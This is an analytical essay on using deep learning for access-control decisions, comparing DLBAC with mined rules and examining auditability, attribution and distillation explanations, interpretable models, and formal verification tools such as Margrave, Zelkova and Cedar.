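Nobi and colleagues reply that the Amazon data cover only a small part of the company and don't reflect the full complexity of its access, which is one reason they made synthetic data. They also regard the imbalance between grants and denials as an ordinary machine-learning problem that also affects EPDE-ML. An organisation could give the rarer class more weight in training or move the decision threshold, although they acknowledge that improving one measure would probably worsen another. They are right that the Amazon data are partial, but the evidence for the network's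 advantage then comes from data that its designers deliberately made difficult, and a real organisation's permissions may be difficult in other ways.

Nobi and colleagues used two policy miners for the comparison with rules. Xu and Stoller's algorithm derives attribute-based rules from existing permissions and attributes. Rhapsody, by Cotrini and colleagues (2018), searches for groups of mostly granted requests that share attribute values and produces a concise rule for each. Nobi and colleagues also classed EPDE-ML as a policy miner, but it is a learned decision model because its random forest makes the decisions itself.

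| Decision maker | What decides | False grant rate | True grant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLBAC | Deep neural network | Below 5% on most datasets | Above 95% on most datasets |
| EPDE-ML | Random forest | 6% to 23% on the synthetic datasets | Below 90% on average |
| Rhapsody | Mined rules | Similar to DLBAC's or lower | 20% to 85% |
| Xu and Stoller's miner | Mined rules | Similar to DLBAC's or lower | 0% to 25% |

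The differences in the last column are very large. Out of 1,000 requests that should be granted, DLBAC at 95% would wrongly deny 50, Rhapsody between 150 and 800, and Xu and Stoller's miner at least 750. Either set of mined rules would disrupt work for most of an organisation's staff. EPDE-ML is much more usable, but at its worst it would permit nearly a quarter of the requests it should deny. Nobi and colleagues conclude that deep learning balances the two errors better than the alternatives, and on these datasets it clearly did.

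### Whether the mined rules had a fair test

Rules generated the correct answers in the synthetic data, so an administrator who had those rules and could see every field would make no mistakes. The experiment therefore measures how well each method recovers an unknown written policy from a sample of its results. This is useful for an organisation whose only record of its policy is the permissions people already have. The experiment doesn't test rules written by experts, which many organisations would be replacing.

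Xu and Stoller's miner may have failed mainly because of the split between training and test data. Miners of this kind search for rules that grant the same permissions as the records they are given. Suppose the true rule, that students may read their own department's documents, covers 100 pairs of students and documents, and 80 of these are in the training data. If the miner treats the other 20 pairs as denials, the true rule appears to make 20 false grants. The miner will then tend to select narrower rules that exclude those 20 pairs, which are the ones used to test it. Nobi and colleagues don't explain how the miner treated missing pairs, but a true grant rate between 0% and 25% is about what this problem would produce. The algorithm also failed to finish on the largest dataset.

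Rhapsody is a better baseline, because Cotrini and colleagues designed it for sparse logs, in which many legitimate requests never appear. Its results depend heavily on its settings. Nobi and colleagues tried several and kept the rules with the highest F1 among those with a false grant rate below 5%. This limit would have excluded a set of rules with a 6% false grant rate, even if it had far fewer false denials. DLBAC had no such limit, but its false grant rate was below 5% on most datasets anyway, so the limit can't explain all of its lead. A fairer comparison would adjust DLBAC's threshold on each dataset until its false grant rate matched Rhapsody's, and then compare their true grant rates.

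The hidden fields affected every method, but perhaps not equally. Suppose the rule for a document depends partly on whether a user has a permanent contract, and the contract field is hidden. Two users with different permissions may then look identical. A network can output a probability of 0.7 for both and get most such cases right, while a miner set to allow few false grants may produce no rule for them. Nobi and colleagues defend the hidden fields by arguing that an organisation's attributes can't realistically be expected to capture everything relevant in its metadata. This is reasonable for comparing two ways of learning from incomplete records. But a person writing a policy can notice that contracts matter and add an attribute for them, which no decision maker in this experiment could do.

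Nobi and colleagues chose these miners largely because they could get the source code, understand it and modify it. Other miners might do better, and Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati's comparison on a document-management policy gave a much more even result. DLBAC's win is more impressive because the synthetic answers came from rules, which might have been expected to favour the miners. It seems that a deep network can beat these two miners by a wide margin when the records are incomplete, but that nobody has shown it beating a well-maintained written policy.

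### Adding the environment, and later models

The original DLBAC has no information about circumstances, such as the time of day or whether there is a fire. *Environment Aware Deep Learning Based Access Control Model* (Chhetri, Bhatt and colleagues, 2024) added a third group of inputs for these. Its main example is an oil factory with sensors for temperature, pressure and gas. When the readings suggest danger, the threat level goes from 0 to 1, and workers should lose access to the boiler room and the pumps.

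Chhetri and colleagues added environmental fields to Nobi and colleagues' data and wrote rules that changed some of the permissions. One rule denies the third operation when an environmental field, a user field and a resource field have certain values. A ResNet trained on the modified data had an accuracy of 95.9%, a precision of 97.1% and a true grant rate of 94.0%. These figures imply that about 46% of the test decisions should have been grants and that the false grant rate was about 2.4%. Chhetri and colleagues report high scores on all five of their synthetic datasets but no comparison with mined rules or an ordinary rule engine.

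A rule engine would have been the obvious comparison. "If the threat level is high, deny access to the boiler room" is one line of policy, and a decision point that checks it will apply it every time. The network has to infer the rule from examples and might miss it for some combination of user and room. An average accuracy of 96% doesn't show how often the network would grant access to the boiler room when the threat level is high. The case for a network is stronger when nobody can specify in advance how circumstances should affect access, but Chhetri and colleagues wrote their rules first and trained the network on the results.

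Their speed results are more encouraging. They ran the trained network on a Raspberry Pi 2, a small and fairly old computer, and submitted the same input 2,117 times. The average decision took 1.82 milliseconds, and the slowest took 3.18. A factory could therefore make decisions on site without waiting for a remote server.

Nobi also applied DLBAC to mobile apps in his dissertation. The network predicted whether an app should get a permission from the characteristics of the app and the context of the device and its user, and it was right in over 88% of cases. How good that accuracy is depends on how often people grant permissions. He suggests using the predictions to recommend permissions and to warn users before they grant something unexpected, so users could still overrule a mistake.

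Later, Llamas and colleagues (2025) used Amazon's Kaggle data to study how to remove particular training records from a model without fully retraining it. Zisad and Hasan's 2026 system uses a language model where DLBAC uses an image network. Other researchers represent users, resources and their connections as a graph, as in *A heterogeneous graph-based semi-supervised learning framework for access control decision-making*. Semi-supervised learning uses unlabelled examples as well as labelled ones, which could help where few decisions are on record. According to the paper, the efficiency and adaptability of learned models have been partly verified, but their explainability and reliability still need work.

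### The pairs that have no access

Most users in an organisation do not need most of its resources, so an important question about DLBAC is how often it would grant an operation on a resource the user has no access to at all.

It is unclear whether the experiment tested any such pairs. Nobi and colleagues describe creating a tuple when a user and a resource satisfy at least one rule. If so, every pair in the synthetic data has at least one permitted operation, and a "denial" means something like not letting a user delete a document they can read. But they also mention 16 combinations of the four operations when describing their plots, and one of those combinations is no access. The data may therefore include some pairs without access, but only a tiny share of those that exist. One dataset has 4,500 users, 4,500 resources and 10,964 tuples, so the tuples cover about 0.05% of the 20.25 million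 possible pairs.

In an experiment on explaining the network's decisions, Nobi and colleagues count 4,581 tuples in this dataset that deny the first operation. The other 6,383 grant it. If the tuples include every pair with access, as the procedure implies, the operation should be denied for about 20.24 million pairs. Suppose DLBAC had a false grant rate of 5% and a true grant rate of 95%, and both rates carried over to all the pairs. It would make

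- 0.95 × 6,383 ≈ 6,060 correct grants, and
- 0.05 × 20.24 million ≈ 1.01 million false grants.

For just one of the four operations, the model would make about 167 false grants for each correct one. The average user could perform that operation on 225 resources without being entitled to, compared with one or two where the grant is correct. The model would need a false grant rate of at most about 0.03% to make no more false grants than correct ones. This problem doesn't show up in the test data because grants and denials are roughly balanced there.

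As with the Amazon data, the 5% rate might not carry over. If every training tuple has at least one permitted operation, the network has only learned which operations to permit for users connected to the resource. A nurse and a payroll server wouldn't resemble any pair in the training data, and nothing in training would push the network's output towards denial for them, so the real rate could be well above 5%. It could also be far lower if unconnected users and resources have combinations of metadata that the network associates with denial.

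Employees would never make most of these million requests in practice, because they don't usually try to open thousands of random resources. But an intruder with a stolen account might, and would need only one useful false grant.

Mined rules can also grant access wrongly, and Nobi and colleagues measured their false grant rates on the same tuples. Denying access by default provides some protection. A rule with four conditions grants access only when all four hold, and few unrelated pairs will meet them by accident. But a badly mined rule with a single condition could open thousands of resources at once.

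Nobi and colleagues could fairly easily check their network's decisions on all 20.25 million user-resource pairs, because they generated the permissions from known rules and could work out the right answers. At the speed Chhetri and colleagues measured for their similar network, this would take about ten hours on a Raspberry Pi, with each pass covering all four operations. An organisation training a model on its own permissions wouldn't have rules from which to work out the right answers, but it could still run every pair through the model, count the grants to people who have no access today, and ask the resource owners to review a sample of them.

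## Explaining and auditing access decisions

Suppose the owner of a history department file discovers that student1 has read it and asks an auditor to investigate. The auditor will want to know why the system granted the request, who approved the basis for that decision, whether the system would decide the same way again, and whether student1 should keep the permission.

### Tracing a grant to its source

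With an explicit policy, the decision point can log the rule that permitted the request. For example, rule 14 might let students on joint degrees read the documents of both their departments. If that rule permitted student1's request, the auditor can look up the version in force on the day of the request, check that student1's attributes met its conditions, and find out from the change history who approved it. Even if the rule was a mistake or the person who approved it left years ago, the auditor knows which human decision led to the grant and can ask whether it was a good one.

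With a learned decision model, the log might show that the network's output for "read" was 0.93 and the threshold was 0.5. This explains very little about why access was granted. Somebody approved the model for use, somebody chose the threshold, and many supervisors granted the permissions in the training data over several years. They all contributed to the grant, but none of them approved it, a statement about joint-degree students, or anything else from which the grant obviously follows.

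Reproducing the decision is easier, and only requires the organisation to keep more records. A network with the same weights gives the same output for the same input, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines, which matter only if the probability is almost exactly at the threshold.

| What the auditor needs | Explicit policy | Learned decision model |
|---|---|---|
| The basis for the decision | Policy version and the rule that applied | Model version, probability and threshold |
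| The inputs | The attributes named in the rule | Every metadata value the model used, and the encoding that turned them into numbers |
| The people responsible | Whoever approved the rule | Whoever approved the model, the threshold and the training data |
| The origin of the basis | The rule's change history | The training tuples and training settings |

The inputs are probably the hardest of these to keep. The rule for joint degrees depends on a few attributes, whereas DLBAC's network used 16 metadata values in the synthetic tests, and any of them could affect the result. In a real organisation, many of these values would come from systems unrelated to access control, where staff overwrite them during ordinary work. The organisation therefore has to save the values at the time of each request, along with their encoding, because a column that stood for "history" last year may stand for "physics"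 now.

A reviewer may also need to decide whether student1 should keep the permission. In an access control list, the reviewer can look at the entry that grants it and delete that entry. A model stores no such entry, so the reviewer first has to list everyone the model would admit, and can't then remove student1's access by deleting an entry.

### What official requirements ask for

NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls for US federal systems, requires audit records to show what happened, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and who and what was involved. A log entry showing that student1 read document1 at 10:42 from a certain address meets this requirement even if it omits the reason for granting access. A system that uses a neural network to decide access could therefore meet this basic standard as easily as one that uses rules.

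An optional NIST addition lets an organisation record more, such as the access control rules invoked. A model has no such rules, so the closest substitute would be its version, probability and threshold. NIST also suggests logging changes to security attributes. If a model uses raw metadata, a routine update in the personnel system can change someone's access, so the organisation would need to log those updates too. Recording all this conflicts to some extent with another optional control, which limits the personal information in audit records. An organisation might need a customer's spending history to reproduce a decision but prefer not to copy it into a log thousands of times.

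The requirements on privileges are harder for a model to meet. NIST tells organisations to specify the access authorizations for each account and to review accounts regularly. Under another control, they must also review the privileges of particular roles or classes of users to check that people still need them, and remove or reassign them if necessary. NIST leaves the frequency to the organisation. If a model made the access decisions, somebody would have to work out these privileges from its outputs before anyone could review them.

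NIST says organisations should permit privileged commands over a network only for compelling operational needs, and should document the rationale in the system's security plan. A high probability from a classifier doesn't provide that rationale.

NIST also advises that the people who administer access control should not administer the audit functions. For a learned model, this presumably means the team that trains the model shouldn't be the only one able to produce explanations of it. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability*, last modified in May 2026, applies the catalogue to cloud services that federal agencies use. It requires irrefutable evidence of who performed certain actions, including modifying and approving data. An organisation could reasonably apply this requirement to the people who edit and approve a model's training tuples, since they have some of the influence that policy authors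 have in an ordinary system.

### Integrated Gradients

Nobi and colleagues tried two existing methods for explaining DLBAC's decisions after the fact. The first, Integrated Gradients (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*), divides the network's output among its inputs, giving each input a score for its contribution.

The gradient measures how quickly a network's output changes when an input changes slightly. It can badly understate the input's influence when the network is confident. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though raising x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

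Integrated Gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline, an input that represents the absence of any signal, and moving in a straight line to the actual input. It adds up the gradients along the way. The score for input i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα,

where F is the network, x the actual input, x′ the baseline, and α the fraction of the distance covered. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the whole change in the output.

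The scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for the baseline, a property called completeness. If the network's probability is 0.02 for the baseline and 0.93 for student1's request, the scores add up to 0.91. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the exact value.

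Someone still has to choose the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image for photographs, but an access request has no equally natural choice. Setting every column to zero describes a user with no department, job title or other properties, which is unlike anyone in the training data. A typical denied user would be a reasonable baseline, but the scores would then reflect how student1 differs from that particular user. Nobi and colleagues don't state which baseline they used.

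The scores also don't show how the inputs combine. Let a be 1 if student1 has the right title and b be 1 if student1 is in the right department, with both 0 at the baseline. One network computes a × b, so it grants access only if both conditions hold. Another computes a + b − a × b, so either condition is enough. Student1 meets both conditions. At the point a = b = α on the path, the gradient for a is α in the first network and 1 − α in the second. Both integrate to 0.5, and by symmetry b also scores 0.5 in each network. The explanations are identical, but if student1 changes department, the first network will deny the next request and the second will grant it.

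Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address interactions between inputs or the logic of the network. They justify it by the properties it satisfies, and claimed in 2017 that no other method satisfies them all. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others later found counterexamples. It gives four other sets of properties, each of which only this method satisfies within a certain class of methods. These results help in choosing between attribution methods, but the two networks above would still get the same scores.

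### What the attributions showed about DLBAC

Nobi and colleagues trained DLBAC on one of their smallest synthetic datasets and examined its decision to let a user called Dave perform the first operation on a resource called projectD. They rescaled the fields' scores to run from 0 to 1, so the scores no longer add up to the change in probability. Umeta4, one of the eight user fields, and rmeta2, one of the eight resource fields, had the highest scores.

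They then took Carol's denied request for projectC and replaced her umeta1 and umeta4 values with Dave's, and the network granted access. In his dissertation, Nobi also computed scores for Carol's denial and instead replaced the fields that scored zero or close to it with values from Dave's request, and the network still denied access.

These results fit the idea that high-scoring fields matter and low-scoring ones don't, with one exception. Umeta4 scored zero for Carol's denial, which Nobi interprets as having no impact on the decision, but replacing umeta1 and umeta4 together had reversed that decision. Perhaps replacing umeta1 alone would have been enough, or perhaps umeta4 matters only in combination with umeta1. An auditor who saw only Carol's scores would have had no reason to look at umeta4.

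To find out which fields mattered in general, Nobi and colleagues computed scores for fifty random requests that should be granted. Rmeta2 was the most influential field, followed by umeta2. They say they used only fifty requests because the method needs a lot of memory and their workstation had 16 GB. Since each request gets its own scores, they could presumably have processed more in batches and averaged the results.

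They tested this ranking on 4,581 tuples for which the network denied the first operation. In each tuple, they replaced the fields one at a time with the values from Dave's granted request, starting with the most influential field and leaving each change in place. The network granted about 5% of the tuples after the first replacement and about a third after the second. The share granted peaked at over half, then fell below 40% after the sixth replacement.

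The fields near the top of the ranking clearly had some influence, because changing the first two of the 16 reversed about 1,500 decisions. But changing the highest-scoring field alone reversed only about 230. The fall after the sixth replacement means that Dave's value for that field made a grant less likely for many of these tuples. Nobi and colleagues suggest that tuples with so many changes resemble other requests that should be denied. Some may also be combinations absent from the training data, in which case the network's output could be fairly arbitrary.

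Part of the rise would have happened with any ranking, because the share has to go from 0% to 100% by the time all 16 fields are replaced. Every tuple would then be identical to Dave's request, and the network would grant all 4,581. Nobi and colleagues could have made a useful comparison by replacing the fields in random order. If two random fields typically reversed 5% of the decisions, the ranking would look very good, but if they reversed 30%, it would have added almost nothing.

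Even a perfect ranking of which fields influenced a decision wouldn't give the auditor a reason for it. A reason would be something like "cardiology nurses treat these patients", which the hospital can check, dispute or decide no longer applies. Rmeta2's having the highest score means only that the network was sensitive to that field. The scores would look the same whether the sensitivity came from a sensible pattern in the permissions or from years of careless approvals.

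Nobi and colleagues propose that administrators could use the scores to decide which metadata to change to grant access. This seems like a bad idea when the metadata record facts. If Carol works in Leeds and an administrator changes her recorded location to London so that she can open a file, the personnel records become false. An attacker could make the same change to gain access.

Attribution may also be the wrong tool for some of an auditor's questions. In 2024 Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for reasonably flexible models, methods such as Integrated Gradients can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. An auditor who wants to know whether student1 would have got access from another department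 can change the department and run the model again. This gives a definite answer about the model, but still not a reason for its decision.

### Turning the network into a decision tree

The second method Nobi and colleagues tried was distillation, which trains a simple model to imitate a complicated one. They ran their tuples through DLBAC, recorded its probability for the first operation for each tuple, and trained a decision tree to predict those probabilities from the metadata. They limited the tree to a depth of eight, so it checks at most eight conditions per request.

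Nobi follows Dave's request through the tree. The first question is whether rmeta2 is below 18. It is 5, so the request goes left, and six more questions lead to a leaf with the value 0.82. This is above 0.5, so the tree grants the request, as the network did. Together, the questions form a rule that grants access if

- umeta0 is between 31 and 63, umeta2 is below 20 and umeta6 is below 50, and
- rmeta0 is below 72, rmeta2 is below 18 and rmeta5 is below 111.

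This looks much more like an ordinary policy than a list of scores does, but the numbers are codes for categories, like those in Amazon's data. If umeta0 were the department, the first condition would cover every department whose code lay between 31 and 63. Nobody could say what those departments had in common, and a different numbering would probably have produced a different rule. Giving each category its own column would allow conditions such as "the department is cardiology", though the tree might need many more questions.

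The rule also doesn't match the attributions. Integrated Gradients identified umeta4 and rmeta2 as the most important fields for Dave's request, but the rule doesn't mention umeta4. Nobi describes the two methods as giving different kinds of insight and recommends using both. They do measure somewhat different things, but an auditor who used both to find out which facts about Dave got him access would get two different lists.

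The leaf's value of 0.82 is the average of the network's probabilities for the training tuples that reach it. Networks usually give probabilities close to 0 or 1 for tuples they were trained on. If this one did, it denied roughly 18% of the tuples that satisfy Dave's rule, and the tree gives those users the same explanation as Dave, for a grant they didn't receive.

Some evidence suggests that the probabilities were close to 0 and 1. The tree's training data contained 8,772 tuples, 80% of the dataset, with an average probability of 0.478. If the 4,581 denials in the replacement test all came from these tuples, the other 4,191, or 47.8% of them, were grants. Such a close match is unlikely to be a coincidence. It also implies that about 5,200 tuples in the whole dataset grant the first operation, fewer than the 6,383 one gets by assuming that the whole dataset has only 4,581 denials.

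Distillation is supposed to work by passing the network's degrees of confidence to the tree, since a probability of 0.7 contains more information than a plain "grant". If nearly all the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, training the tree on them would have been much like training it on the original permissions, and the tree may reflect the dataset as much as the network.

### Fidelity and the cases left over

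Fidelity, the usual measure of how well an explanation model imitates the original, is the share of decisions on which the two agree. If a tree makes the same decision as the network on 950 of 1,000 requests, its fidelity is 95%. Nobi and colleagues don't report their tree's fidelity, and they say in their 2025 review that neither of their two methods guarantees a completely accurate understanding of decisions.

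High fidelity can be misleading in the same way as high accuracy, since a tree that grants everything will usually agree with a network that grants nearly everything. The requests on which the two models disagree may be the ones an auditor cares about. Suppose a network makes 40 false grants in 1,000 requests because it has learned strange exceptions. A small tree can't represent those exceptions, so it denies all 40 requests and agrees with the network on the rest. Its fidelity is 96%, but it can't explain any of the false grants.

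The auditor can at least detect this by running each request through both models. When they disagree, the tree's rule does not explain the network's decision. Cases where the models agree for different reasons, as may have happened with Dave, are harder to detect and still count as successes in the fidelity score.

A deeper tree would usually agree with the network more often, and Nobi and colleagues recommend unlimited depth for more precise rules. But a tree of depth eight can already have 256 leaves, each with its own rule, and every extra level can double that number, so the tree eventually becomes too large for a person to follow.

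### Rudin's case for models people can read

Cynthia Rudin's 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* argues that organisations should avoid using a second model to explain the first. If the explanation model always agreed with the original, she writes, the original would be unnecessary. If it agrees only 90% of the time, it is wrong about the other 10%, and people can't fully trust the explanation or the model it explains. She recommends models that people can read directly, such as short lists of rules or scoring systems with a few whole-number points.

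Researchers disagree about whether such models are less accurate. The 2025 review by Nobi and colleagues describes a trade-off in which performance rises and explainability falls as one moves from written policies to neural networks. Rudin argues that this trade-off often does not exist for structured data with meaningful fields. Many datasets allow many different models with about the same accuracy, and she thinks at least one of them is likely to be simple.

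The evidence from access control is mixed. Mined rules did far worse than DLBAC, which counts against Rudin's argument, although the comparison put the miners at a disadvantage. The fields also had no meaning, so nobody could have used knowledge of the organisation to build a better simple model. Nobi and colleagues could have clarified this somewhat by reporting how accurate their depth-eight tree was on the 2,192 test tuples. If it had come within a percentage point of the network, there would seem to be little reason to use the network.

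Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take a lot of computation and expertise to build. This matters more in access control than in many other fields, because the main reason for using a neural network was to save skilled administrators' time. An organisation with a few thousand low-risk resources might reasonably accept worse explanations in return for less work, but this would be harder to justify for medical records.

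Zachary Lipton argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a long list of rules or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. People may also misuse a model they can read. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Participants who could see how a small model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, possibly because they had too much information.

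An organisation could follow Rudin's advice in access control by training a small tree on its permissions. If a responsible person then reads every branch, corrects the bad ones and approves the rest, the tree becomes an explicit policy, and the organisation has done policy mining. An auditor could then trace each grant to a rule and to the person who approved it, whereas a readable tree that nobody had approved would supply only the rule.

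### Large rule sets are hard to read too

Written policies can also become too large for an administrator to keep in mind when deciding whether to add a rule. The 2025 review describes work by El Hadj and colleagues (2017), who simplified policies by grouping similar rules. On policies with more than 9,000 rules, their method removed up to 10% of the rules, which still left over 8,000.

The best measurements of the resulting mistakes come from firewalls, which use lists of rules to decide what network traffic to permit. Avishai Wool's *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (2004) examined the rule sets of 37 firewalls. Serious errors were common, and more complicated rule sets tended to have more of them. He found the same relationship in a study published in 2010. Firewall rules are more technical than a rule about students and documents, so the error rates may differ, but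 many interacting rules are probably hard to keep track of in both cases.

People can misread even a small policy if its rules conflict. Suppose a rule for a group and a rule for one of its members disagree on whether that member can open a folder. Some systems always follow the rule that denies access, while others follow the more specific rule. In *More than Skin Deep*, Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2011) gave 54 people policy-writing tasks under different methods of resolving conflicts. The method significantly affected accuracy in five of the six tasks, with differences of up to 78%. Participants did better when the more specific rule took precedence than under the method used by Microsoft Windows, which favours denials.

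Machine learning can help people audit an explicit policy. The 2025 review describes work by Martin and colleagues (2006), who generated requests to a university's grades system, recorded the responses, and used a learning algorithm to summarise the policy's behaviour. The summaries revealed requests that exposed bugs. A later system, P-DIFF, learns a decision tree from access logs and uses it to trace a malicious access back to the policy change that allowed it. On data from five real systems, it detected 86% to 100% of policy changes, and 89% of the changes it reported were real. In both cases the explicit policy still made the decisions, so a mistake by the learned model could mislead an investigator but could not grant anyone access.

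The size of a rule set mostly affects whether people can understand the policy as a whole. In a policy of 9,000 rules that only grant access, the decision point can still log the one rule that let student1 read the document, and the auditor can read that rule without looking at the other 8,999. If the policy also contains denials, the auditor has to check how the system resolves conflicts, but only among the rules that apply to the request. Predicting how a new rule will affect other users' access is much harder.

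## Proving what a policy or a model can never permit

An audit examines past requests. A university may also want a guarantee about requests nobody has made yet, for instance that no student can ever read another department's documents. Testing can find a request that breaks this requirement, but it can't show that none exist unless it covers every possible request. For some decision makers, policy verification can show that no such request exists, often in a fraction of a second.

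### From a rule to a formula

The rule that a student may read a document belonging to the student's own department permits a request when

title = student ∧ type = document ∧ operation = read ∧ userDept = docDept,

where ∧ means "and". The requests that the university wants to rule out are those where

title = student ∧ type = document ∧ operation = read ∧ userDept ≠ docDept.

A verification tool joins the two formulas with another "and" and uses a solver to search for values that make the combined formula true. Such values would describe a forbidden request that the policy permits. Here the two departments would have to be both equal and different, so the solver finds that the formula is unsatisfiable. This proves the property for every student and every document, including those in departments that don't exist yet.

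Most such tools use an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. One part of the solver chooses which basic statements, such as "title = student", to treat as true, and another part checks whether the chosen statements can all hold together. If they contradict each other, the solver records the contradiction and avoids every other choice that contains it. This lets it rule out huge numbers of requests without checking each one.

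Suppose the university now adds a second rule, ⟨assistant=yes; type=document; read⟩, so that teaching assistants can read documents. The policy permits a request if either rule matches. The first rule still can't match a forbidden request, but the second doesn't mention departments, and the solver finds these values:

- title = student, assistant = yes, userDept = cs
- type = document, docDept = history, operation = read

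One counterexample is a computer science student who works as a teaching assistant and reads a history document. Whoever wrote the second rule probably thought of assistants as staff.

The solver can't determine whether the rule or the property is wrong. If assistants should see only their own department's documents, the administrator can add that condition to the rule, and the solver will then report that the formula is unsatisfiable. A rule for students on joint degrees would also produce a counterexample, but the university wants to allow that access, so it should change the property to refer to departments in which the student isn't registered.

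### Margrave and Zelkova

Kathi Fisler and colleagues published Margrave, one of the first tools of this kind, in 2005. It analyses policies written in XACML, a standard policy language, by turning them into decision diagrams. A decision diagram is like a decision tree with identical branches merged. Each path ends in an outcome such as "permit" or "deny". To check a property, Margrave searches for a path that matches a forbidden request and ends in "permit".

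Margrave can also compare two versions of a policy and list the requests on which they differ, which its designers call change-impact analysis. An administrator who has just added the rule for teaching assistants could use this to see everyone who gained access, without first specifying a property to check. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes Margrave's analysis as sound but limited to part of XACML. It says a later tool by Hughes and Bultan, which handles a different part of the language, could both miss real problems and report false ones.

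Amazon built Zelkova to analyse the policies that customers write for Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business. John Backes and colleagues described it in 2018. Zelkova translates policies into formulas for SMT solvers. AWS policies can match names against wildcard patterns, so the solvers have to reason about text as well as simple equality. Cutler and colleagues call Zelkova the first symbolic analysis of AWS policies and say its aim is to detect misconfigurations. For example, Amazon uses it to tell customers whether a storage area is open to the public. Neha Rungta, who worked on both Zelkova and Cedar, described this work in a 2022 paper, *A Billion SMT Queries a Day*.

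### Cedar

Amazon's engineers designed Cedar, a newer policy language, so that a solver could analyse it. A Cedar policy begins with "permit" or "forbid". *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that the system denies a request if no permit policy matches it or if any forbid policy does. A university could therefore write its property directly as a forbid policy, and no permit policy added later could override it.

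However, the system ignores any policy that causes an error during evaluation. A forbid policy that looks up a user's department could fail in this way if the user has none on record, and the system might then grant the request. Cedar includes a validator that catches most such errors in advance by comparing the policies with a schema, a description of the kinds of users, resources and operations in the application.

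Cedar's designers illustrate the analysis with a small application for sharing to-do lists. One policy lets all users create lists and see the lists they own, and another forbids interns from creating lists. If an administrator merges the two into a single policy with an exception for interns, the solver looks for a request that only one version permits. It finds one in which an intern called Aaron asks to see the lists he owns. The old policies permit this, but the new one blocks interns from both creating lists and seeing their own. Limiting the exception to list creation makes the two versions equivalent.

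Cutler and colleagues measured how long such comparisons take in three example applications, two of them modelled on Google Drive and GitHub. The median time was 45 to 120 milliseconds, including the translation into formulas, when the two versions were equivalent, and 55 to 134 milliseconds when the new version contained a mistake. Each example has only a handful of policies, so these times don't show how long an analysis would take for an organisation with 9,000 rules. But an administrator with a small policy could run the comparison after every edit.

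Cedar's analysis has three properties that its designers say no earlier policy language combined:

- It is sound, so if the solver reports that there is no counterexample, there is none.
- It is complete, so any counterexample that it reports is a real one.
- It is decidable, so a solver can always reach an answer, given enough time.

The guarantee covers the formulas and the schema, but people still have to make sure both are correct. In the GitHub example, the solver confirmed that splitting one policy into two did not change who had access. When Cutler and colleagues added a new operation to the schema as a subtype of an existing one, the same split did change who had access. An organisation therefore needs to repeat the analysis when the schema changes, even if the policies stay the same.

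The software that makes the decisions can also contain bugs. Cedar's designers wrote a mathematical model of the language in Lean, a system for checking proofs by computer, and proved basic properties, such as that requests are denied by default. This work revealed several bugs. They also ran millions of random inputs through both this model and the real program, where any disagreement meant that one of the two contained a mistake.

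 This testing has uncovered nearly two dozen bugs.

### Where policy analysis stops

Adding features to a policy language generally makes it harder to analyse, and even Cedar's fairly simple groups caused difficulty. Suppose a policy applies only if team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A. This can't happen in a real organisation, but a solver will report it as a counterexample unless a constraint rules it out. A constraint that no team can belong to itself, directly or through other teams, would do so, but applying it to all teams makes the problem undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer every case. Cedar's designers avoid this by applying the constraint only to the teams and other entities that the policies under analysis refer to.

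Rego, a policy language popular for cloud software, is based on the logic language Datalog and lets people define their own recursive rules, so administrators can express more in it than in Cedar. However, no algorithm can decide in general whether two Datalog programs are equivalent, so Cutler and colleagues expect a full analyser for Rego to be difficult to build.

These analyses check what a fixed policy permits. Users can also change permissions, and in 1976 Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman studied how far permissions can spread as a result. They represented permissions as a table with a row for each user, a column for each resource, and the user's rights to that resource in each cell. Commands change the table. For example, one command might let a file's owner give another user the right to read it, and others might create users or files. They asked whether any sequence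 of commands can put a given right into a cell that didn't have it before.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every set of commands. They showed how to write commands that make the table simulate any computer program, so that the right appears in a new cell only if the program stops. An algorithm that answered their question would therefore determine whether any program stops, which Alan Turing had proved impossible.

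Despite this result, the question is decidable for some systems, such as those in which each command makes only one change to the table. The result is also consistent with the guarantees for Cedar. In the to-do application, the owner of a list can share it with the interns, which lets Aaron read it. Cedar's solver can determine that some arrangement of lists and teams would let an intern read the list, but it doesn't determine whether the people using the application could ever produce that arrangement.

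### Checking rules with a random forest

NIST IR 8360, published in 2021, proposes using machine learning to check explicit policies. According to Nobi and colleagues' summary of the reasoning, traditional methods treat a policy as flawless until a test case fails, so somebody has to think of test cases that would reveal every fault. Simulating the policy avoids this, but translating a large or complicated policy into a simulated system may be impractical. The proposed method trains a random forest on the policy's rules and uses it to check their logic, without test cases or a translation.

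A table of rules can serve as training data, with attribute values as the inputs and "permit" or "deny" as the labels. If two rules assign opposite decisions to the same values, no classifier can reproduce both, so the forest's errors may indicate a conflict. This could be an easy way to find contradictions in a policy that nobody has translated into formulas.

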